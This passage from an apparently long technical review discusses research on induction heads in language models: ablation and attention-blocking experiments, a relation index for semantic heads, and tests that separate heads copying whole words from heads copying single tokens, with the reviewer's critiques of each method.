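Changing the labels gives a better comparison. When the same film reviews were labelled "Foo" and "Bar" instead of "Positive" and "Negative", the intact model still got 94.0% right, but it could only have learned what the labels meant from the prompt. Removing the top 1% of induction heads then lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, compared with 2.1 points under the ordinary labels. Removing heads at random lowered it by 1.0 point. The model could still judge sentiment, as its results under the ordinary labels show, but it had largely lost the ability to learn arbitrary labels from examples.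 Removing 3% of the heads instead of 1% did no further damage, so the very highest-scoring heads seem to be the ones that matter for this task.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

A head may do several things, and removing it stops all of them, so Crosbie and Shutova tried a narrower intervention. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to any token that had directly followed an earlier token of the same category. They did this by setting those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weights zero. On "grape", a treated head could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits.

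In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern in the top 1% of heads did about as much damage as removing the heads. In the top 3%, blocking did less damage on the ten-example word tasks, with losses of 17.2 and 18.3 points, compared with 30.0 and 32.2 for removal. (The paper's text gives 18.3 as the largest loss from removal on these tasks, but the table shows that it is a loss from blocking.) In InternLM2-20B, blocking was usually worse than removal. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign of how heavily the heads depend on the pattern. The cause may be more mundane, since a blocked head has to attend somewhere else and may then write misleading information into the residual stream, while an ablated head writes only an average.

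Crosbie and Shutova conclude that induction heads use a "fuzzy" version of prefix matching and copying. Their blocking test doesn't support that conclusion, because it blocked exact matches along with fuzzy ones. The blocked categories included colons, newlines and labels. Every label follows a colon, so the final colon could no longer attend to any earlier label in the treated heads, which would impair a purely literal head as much as a fuzzy one. In the letter tasks, they blocked only these structural tokens and no categories of words, yet performance on the repeated-letters task still fell by 26.0 points, compared with 31.6 under full removal. To isolate fuzzy matching, a test would have to block attention between different words of the same category but not between exact repeats.

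The word tasks give better evidence. As in the 2022 task, an exact match on the colon doesn't determine which label is right. The scoring compared only the permitted labels with each other, so the losses can't come from a failure to follow the format. The removed heads must therefore affect the choice between "Foo" and "Bar", which depends on the categories of the words. They might compare the categories directly or carry information to later heads that do, just as the induction heads in GPT-2 Small work through the name movers.

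Only the attention maps give direct evidence of whether these heads do fuzzy matching. In one head in layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, the final colon attended mostly to "Foo", the correct label, and the last token of "grape" attended to words that had followed earlier fruits. This looks like fuzzy matching in a head that also passes the random-token test. Crosbie and Shutova examined the attention maps of the five highest-scoring heads and found that the preference for the correct label was clearest in later layers, though not consistent. Their ablations therefore show that heads identified by exact matching are needed for tasks that require more than exact matching, but not that those heads do the fuzzy matching themselves.

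Few-shot tasks may depend less on induction heads than these ablations suggest. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* attributes much of the damage to induction heads that are also function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did in three newer models.

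One way around the problem is to choose heads by their effect on an abstract task rather than their behaviour on random tokens. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a task in which the model has to infer a rule. It ranked heads by how much patching them changed the answer, then removed them in order, starting with the highest-ranked. The probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. Removing the lowest-ranked heads from the same layers had a comparable effect only once almost all of the heads were gone.

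### Attending to "pen" and raising "writing"

Researchers studying induction heads had asked whether a head copies the token it attends to. But language also has many relations between different words, so Ren and colleagues investigated whether single heads encode these relations.

Ren and colleagues give an example comparing an ordinary induction head, which copies "nice" after a repeated "a", with what they call a semantic induction head. The semantic head attends to "pen" and raises the logit of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. It may also raise the logit of "nice" if the text describes the pen as nice.

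Despite its name, the head in the "pen" example is different from the fuzzy heads of 2022. A fuzzy head matches the current word to an earlier one, such as "dog" to "chien", and attends to the word after the match. The head in the "pen" example doesn't need to match the current word to anything. It also doesn't copy the word it attends to, but promotes a different word that completes a relation. Given "pen" and "used for", it promotes "writing". Its distinctive computation is therefore in the OV circuit, whereas a fuzzy head's is in the QK circuit.

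*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) uses separate terms for these jobs. "Relating heads" have attention patterns that follow a semantic relation, while "predicting heads" output the answer, such as "vehicle" when the text contains "car". It treats induction heads as a special case of relating heads, with attention shifted to a neighbouring word. Going by the "pen" example, Ren and colleagues' heads would be closer to predicting heads.

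In the literature, "semantic induction head" can mean either a head that completes a relation or a head that matches on meaning and then copies. Saanum (2025) mixes the two senses in a conference paper on induction heads, defining the heads by match-and-copy and then listing Ren and colleagues' finding among the abilities that this simple mechanism can produce. Feucht and colleagues distinguish the 2024 heads, which they describe as encoding syntactic and semantic relations, from their own concept induction heads, which they found by testing for the copying of whole words.

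### The relation index

Ren and colleagues express each relation as a triplet, such as (pen, used for, writing). They call "pen" the "head" and "writing" the "tail", but "first word" and "second word" avoid confusion with attention heads. Their relation index measures how strongly an attention head promotes the second word when it attends to the first. The calculation runs as follows for each head, each triplet and each position in the text after both words have appeared.

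1. Check the attention. The first word must receive more attention than any other token, and more than 2.2 times as much as the runner-up. Otherwise the position doesn't count for this head.
2. Project the output of the head's OV circuit directly onto the vocabulary, skipping all later layers, and apply softmax. This gives every token a probability p. Keep only the tokens that have already appeared in the text, each counted once.
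3. Subtract the mean of these probabilities from each of them, and set any negative result to zero. Call what remains q. Only tokens that the head promotes more than average now have a value above zero.
4. Divide the second word's q by the total:

index = q(second word) ÷ Σ q(t) over all earlier tokens t

Averaging over positions and triplets gives the head's score for that relation.

Suppose the text so far contains five different tokens, and a head attending to "pen" gives "writing" a probability of 0.10, "nice" 0.06, "pen" 0.02, "ink" 0.01 and "desk" 0.01. Subtracting the mean, 0.04, and setting negative results to zero leaves "writing" with 0.06, "nice" with 0.02 and the rest with zero. The index for "writing" is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.08, or 0.75.

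The cut-off of 2.2 comes from the data. When the first word already had the most attention, the ratio exceeded 2.2 less than 5% of the time, so the filter keeps only unusually focused attention. Cut-offs of 2.0 and 2.5 picked out a similar set of heads for the grammatical relations.

The ratio in the last step is less so, because it removes all information about size. If all five probabilities in the example were a thousand times smaller, the index would still be 0.75. A head could therefore score well while barely affecting "writing", or while promoting some word outside the text far more. The printed formula also differs from the description. In step 2, it applies the OV circuit to the vector at the current position, whereas the description calls for the vector at "pen", the position the head attends to. This may only be a slip in the notation, but if the calculation really worked that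 way, the index would not measure what the head outputs when it attends to "pen".

### Heads for grammar and heads for relations

Ren and colleagues applied the index to InternLM2-1.8B, a smaller model from the same family as one of Crosbie and Shutova's. It has 24 layers with 16 heads each. They used 1,000 paragraphs from the AGENDA dataset, which pairs each paragraph with a graph of the relations it describes.

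They first used software to find three kinds of grammatically linked words: subjects and their verbs, verbs and their objects, and modifiers and the words they modify. The highest indices were close to 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat lower for modifiers. As a baseline, they replaced the second word in every triplet with the tenth token of the text, and no head reached 0.1. About ten heads stood out for the object relation, while the subject relation was spread over more heads.

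This baseline rules out heads that score well on any target, but it is a weak control for grammatical relations. Verbs tend to be near their subjects, so a head that promoted words close to the attended one would do better on real subject–verb pairs than on the tenth token, even if it encoded nothing about subjects. Comparing each second word with an unrelated word at the same distance would have been a stricter test.

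For relations of meaning, Ren and colleagues used the seven types annotated in the dataset: part of, compare, used for, feature of, hyponym of (a kind of), evaluate for and conjunction. Between 5 and 15 heads represented each type. Some heads represented several types, and some scored on a relation in both directions, from the first word to the second and from the second to the first. Ren and colleagues also counted which head had the largest index for each triplet, and around 5 to 15 heads came up repeatedly for each relation. One head in layer 2 was common to the grammatical relations, and they suggest that linguists' categories may not match how a model divides its work.

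### Single letters in place of words

These results are weaker support for the "pen" example than they seem, because the model was reading altered text. The things named in the dataset often run to several tokens, and the index can handle only one token at a time, so Ren and colleagues replaced each of them with a single capital letter. They avoided letters such as A and I that mean something on their own, and deleted the most frequent function words.

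So the tests of semantic relations used letters such as "D" and "K", in a sentence that related the two, instead of words like "pen" and "writing". The heads couldn't use the knowledge that pens are for writing, because the letters carry no such meaning. At best, they were extracting a relation from the surrounding text and using it to connect two arbitrary symbols. That is perhaps more impressive than the ability in the example, which depends on knowing what the words mean, but it is a different ability.

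A simpler explanation is that the heads may attend to one isolated capital letter and promote capital letters in general, since these are few and stand out in a paragraph of ordinary words. If the text contained five of them, and a head raised all five equally and nothing else, every pair would get an index of about 0.2. Such a head would score for many relations and in both directions, as some heads in the study did. The paper doesn't compare related letters with unrelated letters from the same paragraph, which would separate the two explanations.

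The grammar tests kept the real words, so this objection doesn't apply to them. For relations of meaning, the evidence shows that certain heads promote one placeholder after attending to another, but not that they retrieve one concept from another.

### When the heads appear in training

Ren and colleagues also asked when these heads form. They trained a model of their own from scratch, with 20 layers of 16 heads, and saved it every 200 steps. Each step covered about 4 million tokens. They divided in-context learning into three levels and tracked each one:

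- **Loss reduction**, the measure Olsson and colleagues used. This improved from the very start.
- **Format compliance**, in which the model gives an answer of the right type even if it's the wrong answer. If the examples end in 0 or 1, it produces a digit. This began at about 400 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens.
- **Pattern discovery**, in which the model gives the right answer. In one task a fruit followed by a month was 0 and a month followed by a fruit was 1. This began between about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, depending on the task.

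In the last tasks to emerge, the model had to say "true" or "false" about whether two words stood in a given relation, such as a part and its whole. Format errors partly explain the delay. At 15,000 steps, the model still answered in the right format only 50–70% of the time on these tasks, which limited its accuracy. Pattern discovery also remained incomplete, as the finished InternLM2-1.8B made mistakes on the classification tasks even with 100 examples.

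The relation index of some heads began to rise at around 1,000 to 2,000 steps, at about the time the model started to find patterns. Some copying scores rose from step 200, while others began to fall from about step 1,000. Ren and colleagues infer that copying supports the first two levels but can interfere with the third, where repeating an earlier label may give the wrong answer. They also infer from the timing of the relation heads that these heads play a crucial role in in-context learning.

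The timing can't support such a strong claim. Much changes in the first few thousand steps of training, so the curves for many unrelated abilities would bend at the same point. Some relation heads also began to rise at the very start, and Ren and colleagues matched those to loss reduction instead. Because the three abilities emerge at different times, a head's rise will usually coincide with one of them.

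The training curves were selective as well. For the grammatical relations, Ren and colleagues plotted only a sample of heads whose index increased, so the curves do not show how many heads stayed flat or declined. They also had to drop the 2.2 threshold because heads early in training seldom attend so sharply to one word, which means the heads in the curves passed a looser test than those in the finished model. All the curves come from a single training run. Olsson and colleagues had at least altered the architecture and seen the improvement in context use change with it.

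Ren and colleagues did not ablate any of their heads, so it is unknown whether the model uses them for anything. They could have tested this fairly directly, because they had a set of heads with high scores for "part of" and a task in which the model judges whether one word names a part of another. If the model uses those heads for the task, removing them should reduce its accuracy more than removing the heads for another relation.

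## 2025: Measuring the copying of whole words

Ren and colleagues' relation index could score only one token at a time, so they replaced longer names with single letters. But many words, and most names, are split into several tokens. To repeat "waxwing", a model may have to produce "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head can copy these one at a time. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues looked for heads that copy the whole word at once, which they call concept induction heads. They patched one head at a time and observed the effect on the model's predictions, and only then checked where the heads attend.

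### Why the last token matters

To copy a word in one step, a head needs a single position where the model has already combined the word's tokens. The last token is the natural candidate, because each position in a transformer can only use information from itself and earlier positions. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Space". After that token, the text could be about the Space Needle in Seattle, the film *Space Jam* or a space station, and the model can't add information about Seattle until it has read "Needle". Sometimes the earlier tokens are enough. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already be able to identify the Eiffel Tower.

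Earlier studies of how models recall facts had also found the last token important. Meng and colleagues found in 2022 that factual information about "The Space Needle" is located mainly at its last token, "le". Geva and colleagues reported in 2023 that early layers collect information about a subject at its last token. Other researchers had found neurons in early layers that respond to the last tokens of long words and famous names.

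In 2024, Feucht and colleagues studied what the vector at the last token contains. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a nearby token from the residual stream at one position. Some probes predicted the current token, some the next one, and others one of the three before. If the vector at "Wars" simply stored the tokens of "Star Wars", a probe should be able to recover "Star" from it.

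Instead, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name. It didn't drop this way at "Star" or at other kinds of token. The test used 5,063 prompts about subjects that Llama-2-7b could complete correctly. The last tokens of about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia showed the same pattern, as did names and words in Llama-3-8b. The team called this "erasure" and suggested that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole.

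Erasure is indirect evidence for this. When a probe fails, the token is no longer readable in the usual way, but that doesn't establish that a meaning has replaced it. The team also tried to use erasure to identify words. They scored stretches of text by how much their tokens faded between layers 1 and 9, and listed the high scorers as the model's "implicit vocabulary". On Wikipedia text, 44.9% of the sequences recovered for Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% for Llama-3-8b. Llama-3-8b's larger vocabulary (128,000 tokens, against 32,000 for Llama-2-7b) may explain part of the gap, since its list contained more long phrases, such as "thank you for your understanding". The team had no authoritative list of a model's words to check the results against.

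The case for the last token therefore rests on the fact-recall studies as much as on the probes. The probes also suggest that models treat ordinary long words much like names. Feucht and colleagues relied on this similarity in 2025 when they used only names to test for the copying of "concepts".

### The test on "waxwing"

The test needs a context that repeats but has no meaning of its own. Feucht and colleagues made one by taking a document, splitting it into tokens and shuffling them. This avoids tokens that the model hardly ever saw in training, which could behave oddly. Suppose the last of the shuffled tokens is "bar". The two prompts then look like this, with a line break where the repeat starts:

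- **Clean:** [random tokens] bar w ax wing / [the same random tokens] bar w
- **Corrupted:** [different random tokens] / [the original random tokens] bar w

In the clean prompt, everything points to "ax" as the next token. The corrupted prompt ends in exactly the same way, but "waxwing" has never appeared, so the model has no special reason to predict "ax". The test for one head then has three steps:

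1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output at the last "bar", one position before the word begins again.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, but replace the head's output at "bar" with the saved one. Leave everything else alone.
3. Read the probability of "ax" at the next position, "w", and subtract the probability it had without the patch.

Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the tokens of a name c. The concept copying score of head h in layer l is the average change over a set C of names:

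concept copying(l, h) = (1/|C|) Σ [P(c₂ | corrupted prompt with patch) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)]

The set contained 1,024 names from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". In this notation, "waxwing" has c₁ = "w", c₂ = "ax" and c₃ = "wing".

A patch at "bar" can change a prediction made at "w" because the head adds its output to the residual stream at "bar", and attention layers above it can move that information forward to "w". If the output contains something like "the word here is waxwing", the model can combine that with the "w" token and raise the probability of "ax". Feucht (2026), in the slides *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, describes this method as patching "at the same place" but looking "one token position ahead".

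Measuring the first token, "w", at "bar" would be more obvious, but it can't separate the two kinds of head because both would make "w" more likely. A token induction head attends to the earlier "w" and copies it, while a head carrying the whole word would raise "w" because the word begins with it. Feucht and colleagues calculated this score for names but set it aside for this reason.

The second token can help distinguish heads that copy whole words from heads that copy single tokens. The model computed its vector for the first "w" before reaching "ax", so that vector contains no information about what came next. A head that attends only to that "w" can copy it perfectly without making "ax" more likely. To raise the probability of "ax", a head must draw on a position further into the word, or on information another head has already brought back from there. On the project's website, Feucht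 and colleagues explain the same reasoning with "cardinals", which splits into "card" and "inals". A head that raises only the probability of "card" is doing some kind of copying, but one that raises that of "inals" at the next step may be carrying the whole word.

This measure runs the later layers as usual after a patch, whereas the 2022 copying score skips them. It therefore counts a head's contribution even when the head writes a concept that only later layers turn into a token.

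### Copying tokens, and a control with random tokens

To find token induction heads, the team kept the procedure but put a string of random tokens, r₁, r₂ and so on, in place of the name. They then measured the first of these tokens, at the position of the patch:

token copying(l, h) = (1/|R|) Σ [P(r₁ | corrupted prompt with patch) − P(r₁ | corrupted prompt)]

Here R is the set of random strings. A random string has no meaning as a unit, so a high score must come from copying the next token.

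The same prompts provided a control for the concept score. Some heads might copy several tokens ahead whether or not those tokens form a word, which would raise "ax" without carrying any meaning. So the team also measured how each patch affected r₂, the second random token. Some heads did raise r₂, but in all four models tested, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. The team took this as preliminary evidence that concept heads copy meaningful units rather than arbitrary lists.

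The comparison is rightly called preliminary because it uses changes in probability, which depend on how likely each token was to begin with. Suppose a patch raises a token's logit by 0.1. A token that started at 1% gains about 0.1 percentage points, but one that started at 0.1% gains only about 0.01. The second part of a name is often fairly likely once the first part has appeared, even with nothing to copy, whereas a random token usually isn't. A threefold difference could therefore come partly from these different starting probabilities. Comparing changes in logits would remove most of this problem.

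A high concept score also doesn't show how much of the name a head carries. The score measures only the second token, so a head that carried "w" and "ax" but not "wing" would score just as well. A head could also convey something about the name without identifying it. If it wrote only "bass player" into the residual stream, that might still raise the probability of "Chambers" after "Paul". The team's later experiments, which patched many heads together and let the model write out the result, give more direct evidence on this.

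### Attention to the end of the word

If concept heads copy whole words, they should attend to the position where the model stores the whole word. Feucht and colleagues give an example with a repeated phrase containing "windowpane", which Llama-2-7b splits into "window", "p" and "ane". At the second "the", when the model was about to copy the word, the top token heads attended to "window", while the top concept heads attended to "ane".

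They measured this with a last-token matching score. The prompt places a name of two to five tokens after a random string, then repeats the random string without the name. The score is the attention from the end of the repeat, x′ₙ, to the last token of the name, cₘ:

last-token matching(l, h) = (1/|C|) Σ A(x′ₙ, cₘ)

For comparison, they put random tokens in place of the name and measured attention to the first of them:

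next-token matching(l, h) = (1/|R|) Σ A(x′ₙ, r₁)

This is the familiar prefix-matching score, with one difference in how they counted attention. Raw attention weights make the first token of the text look important, although a head that rests there reads almost nothing from it. The team instead used value-weighted attention, a method from Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), which multiplies each raw weight a(i, j) by the length of the value vector vⱼ that the head reads from position j, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

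A(i, j) = a(i, j) × ‖vⱼ‖ ÷ Σₖ a(i, k) × ‖vₖ‖

In an invented example, a head gives 80% of its attention to the start token, 15% to "ane" and 5% to "window", and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 2. Multiplying attention by length gives 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.48, so the weighted shares are about 17%, 62% and 21%. Most of what the head reads comes from "ane", even though its raw attention makes it seem idle. Because of the weighting, these scores aren't directly comparable with the prefix-matching scores of earlier studies, or with cut-offs based on them.

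In Llama-2-7b, the heads with the highest token copying scores tended to have high next-token matching scores, and those with the highest concept copying scores tended to have high last-token matching scores. Last-token matching scores were lower overall. The team suggests that attention can spread over a word, since a model may already predict "windowpane" after "window" and "p".

Across all heads in Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying correlated with last-token matching at 0.44. The paired scores therefore share about 40% of their variation for tokens and 19% for concepts (the squares of the correlations). The correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but with about a thousand heads per model, even a correlation of 0.1 would be close to significant at the 0.001 level. The team describes the scatterplots as "quite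 noisy".

So a list of heads that attend to the ends of words would differ a good deal from a list of heads that help copy them. The causal score is the better guide for choosing heads, and other researchers have begun to use it. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), a study of how models handle lists that repeat an item, took its induction heads in Llama-2-7b from the team's causal results. It found that these heads responded most strongly when the second pair of alternatives had the same wording in both sentences, as one would expect from exact matching.

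### Does the head search for the word?

An induction head is supposed to find the right earlier position by matching, but the tests on names don't establish that concept heads do this. In the classic circuit, a previous-token head marks "w" as the token that followed "bar", and the induction head attends to the token with that mark. But a concept head attends to "wing", three positions after "bar". For the same mechanism to work, earlier heads would have to carry the information about "bar" to the end of the word. The chains of previous-token heads that Saanum and colleagues proposed might do this, but Feucht and colleagues measured only where the concept heads attend and didn't trace what directs their attention there.

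It is also possible that some of these heads do no matching at all. In the clean prompt, the name is probably the only coherent one among shuffled tokens. A head that always attended to the end of the most prominent name, regardless of its position in the text, would get a high last-token matching score. If it also copied the name's meaning, it would get a high concept copying score too. Measuring the head's attention from the middle of the repeat would test this, because an induction head should attend from there to a random token instead of the name. The team's later tasks on real text give some reassurance, because the model has to pick out the right word from a list of ten.

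Even if the heads do match, the test does not require them to match loosely. The random tokens before the name repeat exactly, so a head can find the name by exact matching and needs to be flexible only in what it copies. The rhyme head in Claude 3.5 Haiku did nearly the reverse, matching on sound and then copying a literal line break. The concept copying score therefore selects heads for the copying half of the [A*][B*] rule, and does not show whether the same heads can also use "chien" to find a match for "dog".

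### Where the two kinds of head sit

Feucht and colleagues ran the tests on four open models of similar size: two from Meta, one from the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo-2-7b) and one from the research group EleutherAI (Pythia-6.9b).

| Model | Training tokens | Correlation between concept and token copying scores | Overlap between the top of the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | Negative | Smaller |
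| Llama-3-8b | Over 15 trillion | None | Smaller |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Negative | Larger |
| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Negative | Larger |

The team concludes that copying concepts and copying tokens are separate roles. The correlations support this less strongly than they appear to, because most heads in a large model do little copying of either kind, and a coefficient over all of them mainly reflects heads that nobody would call induction heads. The overlap at the top of the rankings is more informative. Each of these models has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 64 heads would share four on average, and two random lists of 16 would usually share none. Every model had a few heads in both of its top-64 lists. In the shorter lists, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b had more overlap than the Llama models, even though the scores in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b correlate negatively over all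 heads. The separation therefore seems clearest in the Llama models.

The top 16 concept heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers, while the top 16 token heads were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. The two groups can still overlap in depth, as in OLMo-2-7b, where the top four concept heads are in layers 10, 10, 15 and 17 and three of the top four token heads are in layers 9, 18 and 21.

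Part of this difference comes from how the scores work. A patch at "bar" can raise "ax" at "w" only if a later attention layer carries the information across. A head in the final layer has no attention layers above it, so its concept copying score must be zero whatever it writes, and a head just below has very few chances to affect the next position. The token copying score has no such limit, because it is measured at the patched position itself. A late head that copied whole words would therefore have a concept copying score near zero.

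That makes it hard to settle the earlier question of where the more abstract heads sit. The result fits the order of the heads in Olsson and colleagues' model better than the order Luger and colleagues saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both orders could hold, though, since Luger and colleagues were describing loose matching, a different ability from whole-word copying.

### How the scores change during training

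Two of the models, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, come with checkpoints saved at different stages of training. Feucht and colleagues picked the top four heads of each kind in the finished models and followed those heads' scores back through the checkpoints.

In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores before their concept scores rose. This suggests that a concept head can start out as a token head. It would make sense for token copying to come first, because it requires only the token's identity, whereas copying a word requires earlier layers to have learned to assemble its meaning. But the pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and four heads per model are too few to establish how common it is.

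*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* gives a reason to doubt that concept heads must begin as token heads. It found that concept heads still developed in models trained with HAPAX, a method meant to encourage in-context learning beyond copying repeated strings of tokens. If HAPAX largely suppresses token induction, concept heads do not need a long period as token heads, though they might still go through a brief one.

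Pythia-6.9b was trained on far less text than the other three models. Based on its response to ablation, the team suggested that its two kinds of head may still be partly fused. Training length can't fully explain the overlap, though, because OLMo-2-7b was trained on twice as much text as Llama-2-7b yet had more heads near the top of both rankings.

### Small effects and mixed heads

Patching a single head has a tiny effect. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 (head 1 in layer 14) has the highest concept copying score and is also the model's top function-vector head. Its score is 0.0011, meaning that patching it raised the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. The second-highest score is around 0.0001.

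A head can be important even if its score is small. Each patch puts one head's output into a run where every other head is processing unrelated text, and the information can then be lost in the further step to the next position. If the model normally relies on many heads to carry a word, patching any one of them will have little effect. Removing concept heads in groups has much larger effects, especially on translation.

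The small scores make the ranking less secure. With 1,024 names, a head could reach an average of 0.0001 by raising the probability of the second token of a single name by ten percentage points and having no effect on the others. It would then rank near the top without copying words in general. Repeating the ranking with a different set of names would show how stable it is. Head 14.1 may also account for much of the 0.44 correlation between concept copying and last-token matching, because it scores ten times higher than any other head and an ordinary correlation coefficient is sensitive to outliers. A rank correlation would be less sensitive to them.

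Some heads don't fit into either group. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score, but it also attends to the ends of words, including the "ane" in "windowpane". Head 13.23 ranks among the concept heads, yet it has a next-token matching score of about 0.20. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. If so, token and concept heads are two ends of a range, and the cut-off between them is partly a choice, as it was for ordinary induction heads.

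The term "concept" is also broader than what the test measures. Here it means a multi-token word or name, and the heads were scored only on names. The test doesn't cover abstract ideas such as justice, or the meaning of a whole sentence. It can't even be applied to a single-token word, because there is no second token to measure.

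## 2025: Removing one kind of head at a time

Feucht and colleagues patched single heads and ranked them twice, once for copying tokens (token heads) and once for copying whole words (concept heads), but the effects were tiny. To test whether a model depends on these heads, they removed the top heads of each ranking in groups. If copying has two routes, removing the concept heads should impair different tasks than removing the token heads.

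### Ten words and their counterparts

The team used prompts they call vocabulary lists. Each gives ten numbered words, then a second numbered list of their counterparts that stops after "10.", and the model has to supply the last word. One French list begins with "complètement" and ends with "saumons". Its English list gives "completely", "unconstitutionality" and seven more words, so the right answer is "salmon".

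In the translation tasks, which cover five languages, the counterpart is the English translation. In other tasks it is a synonym, an antonym, or the same English word in all capitals or with its first letter capitalized. Two further tasks require exact copying, one of a list of English words and the other of nonsense items made of random tokens, such as "comes look".

The team ran 1,024 prompts per task and scored only the first token of the answer. For tasks that required changing a word, they left out pairs that begin with the same token, because a model could get those right by copying the original. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, here taken over 1,024 random documents from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They removed more and more heads in the order of one ranking, then repeated the process with the other.

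Because the items are numbered, a head can find the right word by exact matching. The final "10." matches the "10." before "saumons", whether the task is to copy the word or translate it. A token induction head that finds this match will promote the start of "saumons", which helps with copying and hinders translation. The model therefore has to look in the same place for both tasks but write different words. Like the concept copying score, these tasks test the copying half of the [A*][B*] rule, not fuzzy matching.

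### Opposite losses in Llama-2-7b

The two removals had nearly opposite effects in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Example | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | chiens → dogs | Large loss | Little change |
| Synonyms | begin → start | Large loss | Little change |
| Antonyms | messy → neat | Large loss | Little change |
| Capitals | coin → COIN | Little change | Little change |
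| English copying | coin → coin | Little change | Little change |
| Nonsense copying | comes look → comes look | Little change | Fails |

Removing about 80 concept heads, or 8% of the model's 1,024 heads, produced the widest gap between translation and nonsense copying. The team plotted accuracy as a share of what the intact model achieved. This puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it can make small changes look large. The intact model was poor at synonyms, for example, so losing a few points there would look like a big drop.

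The model could still copy English with either set of heads removed, presumably because either route is enough. Token heads can repeat the tokens of "coin", while concept heads can carry its meaning, from which later layers can recover the word. The result doesn't show which route the intact model normally uses, or whether there are other routes. If there are only two, removing both sets of heads together should make English copying fail, but Feucht and colleagues removed only one set at a time.

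They also compared the two sets with each other rather than with random heads from the same layers, the control Crosbie and Shutova used. Concept heads are mostly in early-to-middle layers, and translation may be especially sensitive to damage there. The model could still copy nonsense, so it wasn't broken in general, but a random control would show how much of the translation loss is specific to concept heads. Removing function-vector heads also harms translation, so the loss alone doesn't prove that the model can no longer carry a word's meaning.

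When a task survives the removal of some heads, the result is also hard to interpret, because lower-ranked heads may be doing the same job as the ones removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) groups heads by their weights and finds one group responsible for virtually all of a model's ability to use repeated random text. Earlier behavioural tests would pick out five heads in this group, which account for only 60.8% of that ability. Removing any one of the others has almost no effect. So when translation survived the removal of the top token heads in Llama-2-7b, lower-ranked token heads could still have been contributing to it.

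### Other models and shorter words

In all four models, removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms much more than the other tasks. The other results varied by model. In Llama-3-8b, the capitalisation tasks seemed to use both kinds of head. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying, which the team attributes to overlap between the two groups of heads.

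Pythia-6.9b is the clearest exception. Removing its token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, while capitalisation and English copying stayed relatively high. The team says it has no good explanation, though it suggests partial fusion. That would account for the damage to translation, but English copying would be expected to suffer too, since the same heads would serve both routes for copying. Perhaps the two weakened routes together were still enough to copy an ordinary word.

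The experiment might also simply have separated words of several tokens from words of one. To check this, the team repeated part of it in Llama-2-7b with 256 prompts per task, controlling the number of tokens in each word. With single-token French words, removing concept heads harmed translation less, but still more than it harmed exact copying. The difference was clearer with words of two or three tokens.

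Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads may help translate single-token words. Another explanation is that the ranking depends on a name's second token, so a head that carries the meaning of only short words could rank too low to be ablated.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

The team also let the models write freely with their top 32 token heads removed. They showed Llama-2-7b a long literary sentence twice and had it begin a third copy. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. With the heads removed, the model paraphrased it, dropping "not without pleasure", turning "in many cases" into "many times" and changing the word order, but keeping the unusual word "opalescent". One would expect this if the model were still copying meanings, since "opalescent" has fewer alternatives than "in many cases".

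The result was similar for a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list. Llama-3-8b was the only one of the four models to produce a correct equivalent, rewriting the loop as a list comprehension, which is a more compact form. Llama-2-7b also wrote a list comprehension, but it treated the data as a list of lists.

The prose paraphrases weren't always faithful either. In the original, the narrator rereads comments on a poet's lines, but in OLMo-2-7b's version the narrator rereads the lines themselves. Pythia-6.9b added that the narrator found the comments true and agreed with them. When the team removed only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening, Pythia-6.9b copied the sentence almost word for word.

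These are individual examples, and the team chose 32 heads because that was enough to cause paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. A stronger test would score wording and meaning separately across many sentences, to show how often the wording changes while the meaning stays the same.

Free writing also showed that a model can do well on the scored list task and still be unable to copy a list by itself. The task supplies the first nine items of the second list, so the model only has to begin the tenth. In free writing, after seeing an English vocabulary list twice, Llama-2-7b without its 32 token heads wrote sentences containing some of the words. Llama-3-8b copied the list but left out the numbers. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words, and OLMo-2-7b produced lines such as "English to French" instead.

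### Two routes in human reading

The term "dual route" comes from a psychological theory of reading, in which readers can either convert letters into sounds, which also works for made-up words, or recognise a whole word and go directly to its meaning. In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" as "parrot" and "college" as "school". The patient could reach roughly the right meaning without being able to sound out the word, a condition called deep dyslexia.

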